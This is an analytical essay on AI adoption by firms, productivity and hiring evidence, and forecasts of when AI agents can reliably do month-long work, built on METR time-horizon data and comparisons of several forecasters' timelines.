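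The Bureau has changed its question twice, which makes longer comparisons unreliable. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and the broader wording that followed produced much higher figures. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share using AI slipped to 24.2%. The drop in use is too small, and the wording too new, to show that adoption has stalled.

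Other surveys find far more use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a figure of 86% from a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme. These small businesses are not typical, and firms that say they use AI can use it very little. The executives in the first survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the businesses that used AI had fully built it into their core operations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Census researchers Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

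The low Census figures are mostly evidence of slow adoption. Nearly every firm writes emails, keeps accounts and answers customers, and AI has been able to help with these tasks for years, so its weakness at month-long projects can't explain why about three-quarters of firms don't report using it. Firms of all sizes can buy the same models, so the models' limits don't easily explain a gap in use between large and small firms, though a large firm also has more departments where someone might be using AI.

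The figures are much less informative about firms that already use AI. A firm may use it in only three functions because its managers haven't yet tried it in the others, or because they tried agents there and the agents failed.

### Code, profits and revenue

Software data comes closer to separating the explanations, because the people in it have already adopted AI. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

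Weak links would produce this pattern. If writing code were a little over a third of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same would raise releases by about 30%. The remaining work would include deciding what to build, testing it, and fitting it to what customers already use. Slow adoption by developers can't explain the gap between activity and releases, but slow reviews by colleagues and cautious release schedules could. Some of the extra activity may also be trivial changes. This is moderate evidence that work other than writing code now limits software output, and weaker evidence that AI can't do that work.

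Downloads depend on customers, who may be slow to change even when the product is good. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, looked for signs that firms were replacing purchased software with programs they had built with AI agents. They found that the capacity to build software had grown faster than the market had changed. Purchased software's share of US investment even rose. But 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey of organisations in 97 countries reported forgoing at least one purchase because they could build the software themselves. Malo and colleagues warn that nobody has measured how much spending this displaced or whether the replacements work reliably. Firms also have to maintain what they build, which is the kind of long task that agents have difficulty with.

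Reports of profits are even harder to interpret. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Small businesses are more positive. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 44% described the financial effect of AI as mostly or completely positive, while 27% had seen no effect so far.

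Profits could stay flat because AI only speeds up short tasks that don't limit a firm's output, because the firm hasn't reorganised its work around AI, or because competitors gained just as much and customers got the benefit through lower prices. A survey of profits can't distinguish these explanations unless it also asks which tasks firms tried to hand over to AI and what happened.

AI companies' revenue shows that many customers have adopted AI quickly. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, from September 2026, cites unnamed sources for that figure. In August, Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. Together, the two companies' revenue is less than half of 1% of US GDP, but it has grown very fast. The revenue doesn't show that AI does long tasks, because customers may be buying a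 great many short ones. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, although the agents are reliable only on short tasks.

Revenue could become a better test later. If AI could do only short tasks, and those tasks became very cheap, the share of income going to AI companies should eventually fall, as computers' share did after 2000. If AI moved into longer work, AI companies would keep having new services to sell, and their share could keep rising. The rise so far fits both cases, because computers' share also rose in the late 1990s before it fell.

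### Young workers in exposed jobs

Short-horizon-only AI should affect junior workers first, because they do more of the brief, closely supervised tasks, while experienced colleagues plan the work and take responsibility for the result. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers.

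If AI is the cause, firms in those occupations have adopted it enough to change whom they hire. That is evidence against slow adoption there, but it doesn't show whether AI can do long tasks.

The age pattern may also have a simpler cause. Firms usually adjust by not filling vacancies, which affects new workers most even if AI can do everybody's job equally well. In the PYMNTS survey, small businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. A weak job market could have the same effect even without AI, since firms reduce junior hiring in most downturns.

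If the gap spread to experienced workers, it would be stronger evidence that AI had started to do long work, because planning and coordination would no longer be protecting them. There is little sign of this so far. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of business owners using AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in changing their operations, were more likely to report falling employment. Once they allowed for these factors, workers' use of AI for individual tasks made no significant difference. Job losses seem to follow when a firm reorganises, which takes much longer than subscribing to an AI tool.

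These series don't show why people still do the long tasks, but companies that build AI offer a useful comparison. OpenAI has the newest models, expert users and a strong incentive to delegate work to its agents, yet those agents still fail most tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Slow adoption therefore can't fully explain why people still do long tasks in 2026, though it could become the main reason if models improve faster than other firms adapt.

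### When use lags behind ability

If a model could reliably complete month-long projects, the short-horizon period would be over in the laboratory. Elsewhere, people would keep doing those projects until firms gave the model access to their records, decided who was responsible for its mistakes, found ways to check its work and changed jobs designed for people.

Adoption of today's AI gives a rough idea of the possible delay. According to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), a Russian report on an OECD review, 20.3% of firms in OECD countries used AI in 2025. The OECD projects that about 45% of all firms, and more than 80% of large firms, will use it by the end of the decade.

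Suppose a model can reliably do month-long work in 2029, and the share of firms using it for such work grows by eight percentage points a year, about as fast as AI use has grown in the Census survey. Half of firms would then be using it this way in 2035, six years after AI in the laboratory stopped being limited to short tasks. Half of workers would be at such firms sooner, because large firms adopt first. In Bonney and colleagues' data, the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers.

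Firms' plans also suggest a delay. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared how many firms expected to use AI with how many did six months later. In 2023, use grew much less than firms had expected. By late 2025 their expectations were nearly right: just over 20% planned to use AI, and just over 21% did by the second quarter of 2026. Firms now seem to adopt AI about as fast as they intend to, but they plan for little change. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% and cut employment by only 0.7% over three years. If AI could do long tasks well by then, most of these firms would have no plan for it.

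Firms that are slow to adopt AI would also hold back those that adopt it quickly. If half of the economy's work took place in firms where people still did everything, and the economy needed both halves in fixed proportions, total output could at most double, however capable AI became in the other half.

Firms may adopt long-horizon AI with less delay than today's tools. Much of the work of adopting AI is connecting software, moving records and rewriting procedures, and an agent that can run a month-long project could do a lot of that itself. A firm also has more reason to hurry to adopt a tool that can replace a department than one that saves each employee an hour a week. New companies could start with AI doing the long projects and take customers from established firms that had not changed.

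Such competition is weakest where the law requires a person to sign or customers insist on one. Hospitals, courts and government offices could keep people in charge of long tasks for many years after AI can do them. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of small businesses had gained customers who wanted a person to do the work.

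## Forecasts of when the short-horizon period ends

Firms can be slow to adopt long-horizon AI only once it exists, and forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when that will be. Much of the disagreement comes from how long a task AI can do now, how long a task it needs to be able to do, and how quickly it is getting there. If the time horizon grows at a steady rate,

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

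The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target time horizon to the current one. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings, which would take about 40 months at seven months each.

The table applies the formula to two starting points. METR's November 2026 results put the longest tasks that AI can do on METR's own suite at about one working week, and Naam puts the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal work at 16 minutes. The doubling times are METR's newest estimate, its original one and a slower rate for comparison.

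| Start | Target | Doublings | Months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Months if it doubles every 7 months | Months if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour week | One month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 | 14 | 25 |
| 40-hour week | One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 | 40 | 68 |
| 16 minutes | 40-hour week | 7.2 | 26 | 51 | 87 |
| 16 minutes | One month | 9.3 | 33 | 65 | 111 |
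| 16 minutes | One year | 12.9 | 46 | 90 | 154 |

Starting from November 2026, these dates range from June 2027 to September 2039. All are less than twenty years away, and the short-horizon period would have to last twenty years for people to plan a career around it. The last row would take twenty years if the time horizon doubled every 19 months. That is about the rate calculated from OpenAI's 80% success rates between March and October, so the period could last that long even if progress never stopped.

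### Choosing the start and the target

The formula gives a sensible answer only if both lengths describe the same kind of work at the same success rate. A month of real work is a reasonable target. As Second Thoughts points out, few jobs require much planning beyond a month, so an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely in a month could automate much of the economy. But a month-long task of the kind in METR's suite is easier than a month of real work. On METR's 16-point scale of messiness, the tasks in its two harder collections averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

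The row from 16 minutes to a month is therefore probably the closest to broad automation, and it gives a wait of nearly three to more than nine years. A forecaster who starts from METR's 40 hours has to raise the target instead. Treating a year on METR's tasks as equivalent to a month at work allows for a twelvefold gap, but that figure is only a guess. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap isn't growing quickly. Naam finds a 33-fold gap at OpenAI and says it is widening. At a doubling time of seven months, the difference between the two estimates changes the forecast by about two years.

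For large software projects with a clear specification, the short-horizon period may be nearly over already. Redwood Research estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. The estimate's author had expected a factor of about four. If the higher ratio held for the newest models, their time horizon on such tasks would be about five months of work.

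Choosing a target is difficult enough that some forecasters have looked for another method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. The expert that AI Futures Project consulted gave an interval of 16 to 4,000 hours for matching human coders, a range of eight doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the choice of target alone could move the date by more than four and a half years.

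They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They estimate how often the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles, then continue the trend. For example, if AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast and the excess doubled every six months, programmers would be 2 times as fast after six months, 3 times after a year and 5 times after eighteen months. This avoids the question of task length, but it still needs a target, and it depends on programmers knowing how much faster they are.

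If the difficulty of OpenAI's tasks hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's, a small improvement would have carried the company's 80% horizon well past 16 minutes. The horizon barely moved between March and October, probably because OpenAI's tasks get harder in a different way or because the changing mix of tasks hid the improvement. In either case, forecasters can't assume that the first doubling from 16 minutes will be easy.

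### How the trend might bend

The main argument for a steady exponential is that it has fit the data so far. In METR's first paper, a two-parameter exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of frontier models' horizons. The paper had only 12 such models, so a curve with more parameters would probably have fit the noise. Horizons would also double steadily if error rates shrank at a constant proportional rate.

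One argument for faster growth is that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if superintelligence is coming, the trend must bend upwards. This assumes that superintelligence is coming, but someone who trusts the exponential could equally conclude that it isn't coming on the current path. A superintelligence also needn't have an infinite horizon. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, AI's time horizon would grow from a working week to a thousand working years in less than five years, and few people would care about the difference between that and an infinite one.

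A better argument is that longer tasks are easier to split up. In a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence revising her January forecast, Cotra observes that several people can't usefully work together on debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, though the parts keep affecting each other. A month-long project often benefits from a written design and separate assignments, and people nearly always break up projects that would take one person years. Few year-long projects are therefore indivisible in the way an hour of debugging is.

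If this were completely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. That target would be only one doubling beyond a working week on Cotra's scale. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to do it. On that view, horizons measured in one person's time should start growing faster than exponentially at about the length METR is now measuring.

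Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into short tasks will fully work. She guesses that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. The argument also concerns real work, so completing week-long benchmark tasks is not enough to start the acceleration. Employers sometimes hire people for years after a week's trial, because people who do well for a week usually do well for longer. AI agents can already complete many such trial tasks but can do far fewer of the jobs.

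A modest speedup or slowdown in the trend changes a forecast much more when the target horizon is many doublings away than when it is only a few. In the next table, the first doubling takes a given time, and each later one takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Trend | 40-hour week to a year, starting at 3.6 or 7 months per doubling | 16 minutes to a year, starting at 3.6 or 7 months per doubling |
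|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 16 or 31 months | 27 or 52 months |
| Steady | 20 or 40 months | 46 or 90 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 26 or 50 months | 87 or 169 months |

The shape of the curve makes little difference to forecasts that start from the benchmark, which all give a wait of one and a half to four years. It matters much more for forecasts that start from OpenAI's 16 minutes, where the same small changes in shape move the wait from about two years to fourteen.

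### The S-curve and why the data cannot rule it out

A trend that levels off is a more serious possibility than one that slows. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau is about as plausible as continued exponential growth. The S-curve they fitted to the horizons of 15 leading models has its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, at 6 June 2025. METR had thought any such point was far in the future.

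An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes on the suite they used, so the curve would level off at roughly four and a half hours. Even doubling GPT-5's higher figure from the January suite gives about seven hours. METR has since estimated roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so this simple version has failed.

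Their other model treats an AI system's time horizon as the product of two components, its basic ability and its reasoning. Reasoning here means training to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another levels off, and finally stops growing. For example, if two components each doubled every year, their product would quadruple every year until one levelled off, and then it would only double.

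They estimate that growth in basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that growth in reasoning would do so in June 2026. The model's forecast closely follows METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Their explanation resembles the argument that extra computing for reinforcement learning gives a one-time boost, but that argument predicts slower growth after the boost, not an end to growth. In their model, exponential growth continues only with another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

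Later evidence is mostly against a plateau starting in mid-2026. METR's November doubling time was still short, and METR found progress speeding up in its review of Anthropic. OpenAI's nearly flat 80% horizon fits a plateau better, though it has other explanations. A new wave of progress, such as AI speeding up research, could also have replaced reasoning as the source of growth, which the model allows for.

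Ge and colleagues report that their S-curves fit the data better than METR's exponential, but this is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge. Their curves have more parameters, they tested them on the same data they fitted, and they measured errors in hours instead of ratios. A curve that misses a two-hour horizon by 20% is off by 24 minutes, while one that puts GPT-4's four-minute horizon at eight minutes is off by only four. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models and gives little weight to the years in which the exponential fitted well.

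The same difficulty affects everyone who tries to choose a curve early. If E is the horizon on a steady exponential and K is the ceiling, an S-curve that starts on the same path gives a horizon of

E / (1 + E/K)

| Date, if horizons double every 3.6 months | Steady exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of one month | S-curve with a ceiling of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 hours | 32 hours | 39 hours |
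| 7 months later | 160 hours | 82 hours | 148 hours |
| 14 months later | 640 hours | 132 hours | 485 hours |

METR would currently have to distinguish 40 hours from 32 to detect a ceiling of one month. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to contain every figure in the last row. A ceiling could end progress towards broad automation within about a year without showing on the chart for some time.

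### The current dated forecasts

The earliest dates come from AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would end the short-horizon period in the laboratory.

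METR's review of Anthropic was the largest reason. The group used METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration to calculate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The group then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman researcher would arrive.

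| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
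| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates agree well, but the methods share much of their evidence, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be. The February date depends heavily on METR's estimate being right, because the method discards every run that doesn't match it. The date moved later when the group also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. METR thought the overall pace could plausibly be as low as 1.3 times the historical rate. AI's contribution would then be about 1.24 times, barely above the May figure, and most of the reason for the new forecast would disappear.

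Others who accept METR's finding are less sure of the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a superhuman researcher a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date.

Larger groups of forecasters gave much later dates, though before METR's report. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, forecast August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical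 occupation. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

Combining the experts' two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. But the panel's definition is demanding, because the date would be delayed if AI fell short in even one occupation. AI could take over most of the economy's long-horizon work years earlier.

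### The multi-decade case

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work and a 30% chance that it would happen within 10. He considers revenue a better guide than benchmarks to when this will happen, since nobody knows how impressive AI must look before it can replace remote workers.

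Erdil first estimated what full automation would be worth. Wages for jobs that people can do from home come to about $7.4 trillion a year in the US, which suggests roughly $20 trillion worldwide. He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI. If that revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But annualised revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that rate it would take centuries. Erdil thought growth would fall between these two paths, with the growth rate dropping by about 30% each time revenue doubled. He compared this with the internet industry, whose revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and at most twice more, after inflation, in the 25 years since.

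He also expects AI agents to need at least as much computation as the brains of the workers they replace. If chip prices keep falling as they have, and the world spends $10 trillion a year on AI computing, data centres would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains in around 20 years. This is a rough guess because nobody knows how efficiently future AI will use its computation.

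Fortune reports that Nvidia's revenue reached $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 106% in a year. Its annualised revenue was therefore rising by about $50 billion a quarter, two and a half times as fast as the linear trend Erdil described. If revenue kept doubling every year from that level, it would reach $20 trillion in less than six years. If growth slowed in the way Erdil expected, it would take about 15 years, until about 2042. The strong results have shortened the wait by a few years, but it could still be long if growth slows, which it has not yet done.

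Erdil disagrees with the AI Futures Project mainly about whether AI research can speed itself up without the rest of the economy. He thinks automating a researcher is about as hard as automating remote work in general, because both involve messy situations that coding tests leave out. He also expects shortages of computing capacity and data to limit what automated researchers could achieve. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while computing capacity no more than doubled. METR's estimate of nearly twice the old pace at one company is far short of tenfold, so it is evidence for a weaker feedback loop than the one he doubted.

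### How earlier forecasts have done

Progress on METR's tasks has been much faster than the forecast implied by METR's original trend. A horizon of about an hour in early 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but METR reported a horizon of about a working week.

In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed that the best agents would pass 100 hours. If the reported horizon of a working week is for 50% success, her January median was a little less than one doubling too low, and her revised guess still looks more than one doubling too high. If it is for 80% success, the 50% horizon would probably be well over 100 hours, and her revised guess would look right. Another problem with the revised guess is that METR had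 no task suite that could measure such long horizons when she made it.

She also gave a 10% chance that companies would fully automate AI research during 2026. By November, people were still directing most of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have also tended to be too cautious about benchmarks. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, another of the institute's 2026 publications, says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is only a moderate reason to move the panel's long-range dates earlier, because its members may be right that high benchmark scores are a poor guide to when AI will match professionals in every occupation.

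The biological-anchors report made a much larger error. Astral Codex Ten explains that Cotra's model assumed that the computation available for training, adjusted for better methods, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from better methods, which Cotra expected to improve efficiency by around 30% a year, based largely on one study of image recognition. The real figure was about 200%. She had said she spent the least time on this part of the model.

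The mistake had a large effect because the model required so much growth. Growing a trillionfold takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year but only 12 at 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson's later version, which added AI's help with research, gave a median of 2043. Correcting its growth rates moved the median to 2030, while changing the assumed effective horizon length made much less difference.

*AI 2027* is harder to score because the result depends on what one measures. The scenario, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described an intelligence explosion in 2027, though they later clarified that this was their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By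 July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the 65% figure to about 75%. In November, the group calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds the scenario more than 100 times too optimistic about real research tasks. The more favourable scores are the group's assessments of its own scenario, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because AI can speed up research a great deal while still being unreliable on hour-long tasks.

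The group's dates have also moved a long way in both directions.

| When | What the group forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | An intelligence explosion in 2027 as the single most likely year |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than in its earlier model |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates overall; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
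| November 2026 | All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 |

The December entry comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the April 2026 entry from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after one report. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a date that moves three years after one report could move back. Zvi argues that the change came too late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting rapid acceleration for months.

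### Weighing a short, a long and an indefinite period

Because the possible outcomes differ so much, a forecaster can give a probability to each of three cases instead of a single date. In the short case, the time horizon on real work keeps doubling at something like METR's recent rate. In the long case, it starts from minutes and doubles slowly, or it levels off until someone discovers a better method. In the indefinite case, it levels off below what broad automation requires, and nobody finds a way past the limit.

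The weight on each case should reflect how much independent evidence supports it. AI Futures Project's six methods share so much evidence that they should count as little more than one forecast. Past underestimates of benchmark progress favour the short case, while OpenAI's nearly flat 80% horizon favours the long one. The indefinite case needs some weight because a ceiling would be hard to see in advance, but it shouldn't get much just because nobody can rule it out. Forecasters also have to add the chance of a deliberate slowdown, which AI Futures Project leaves out of its dates.

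The following mixture uses invented numbers for illustration. It measures the time until AI can reliably do month-long work, and adoption by firms would come later.

| Case | Weight | Chance it has ended in 4 years | Chance it has ended in 10 years | Chance it has ended in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Long | 40% | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| Indefinite | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
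| Weighted total | 100% | 38% | 61% | 79% |

The forecaster's median is about seven years, but the median is a poor summary of such a wide forecast. The forecaster gives a 38% chance that the period ends before a student starting university now graduates, and a 21% chance that it is still going in twenty years. The forecast has no average length because it includes a case in which the period never ends.

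Moving 15 percentage points of weight from the short case to the long one lowers the chance that the period ends within four years from 38% to 27%. It raises the chance that the period lasts more than twenty years only from 21% to 23%, because most of that chance comes from the indefinite case. Whether AI has a ceiling therefore matters most for someone deciding whether to train for a long career, while the current growth rate matters more for a firm planning its next four years.

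The forecaster can update the weights on new evidence with Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability of the evidence in that case and then rescaling the weights to total 100%. Suppose the forecaster thinks OpenAI's 80% horizon has a 70% chance of at least quadrupling during 2027 in the short case, 25% in the long case and 5% in the indefinite case. If it does, the weights become about 75%, 24% and 2%, and the chance that the period ends within four years rises to about 61%. If it doesn't, the weights become about 23%, 52% and 25%, and that chance falls to about 21%.
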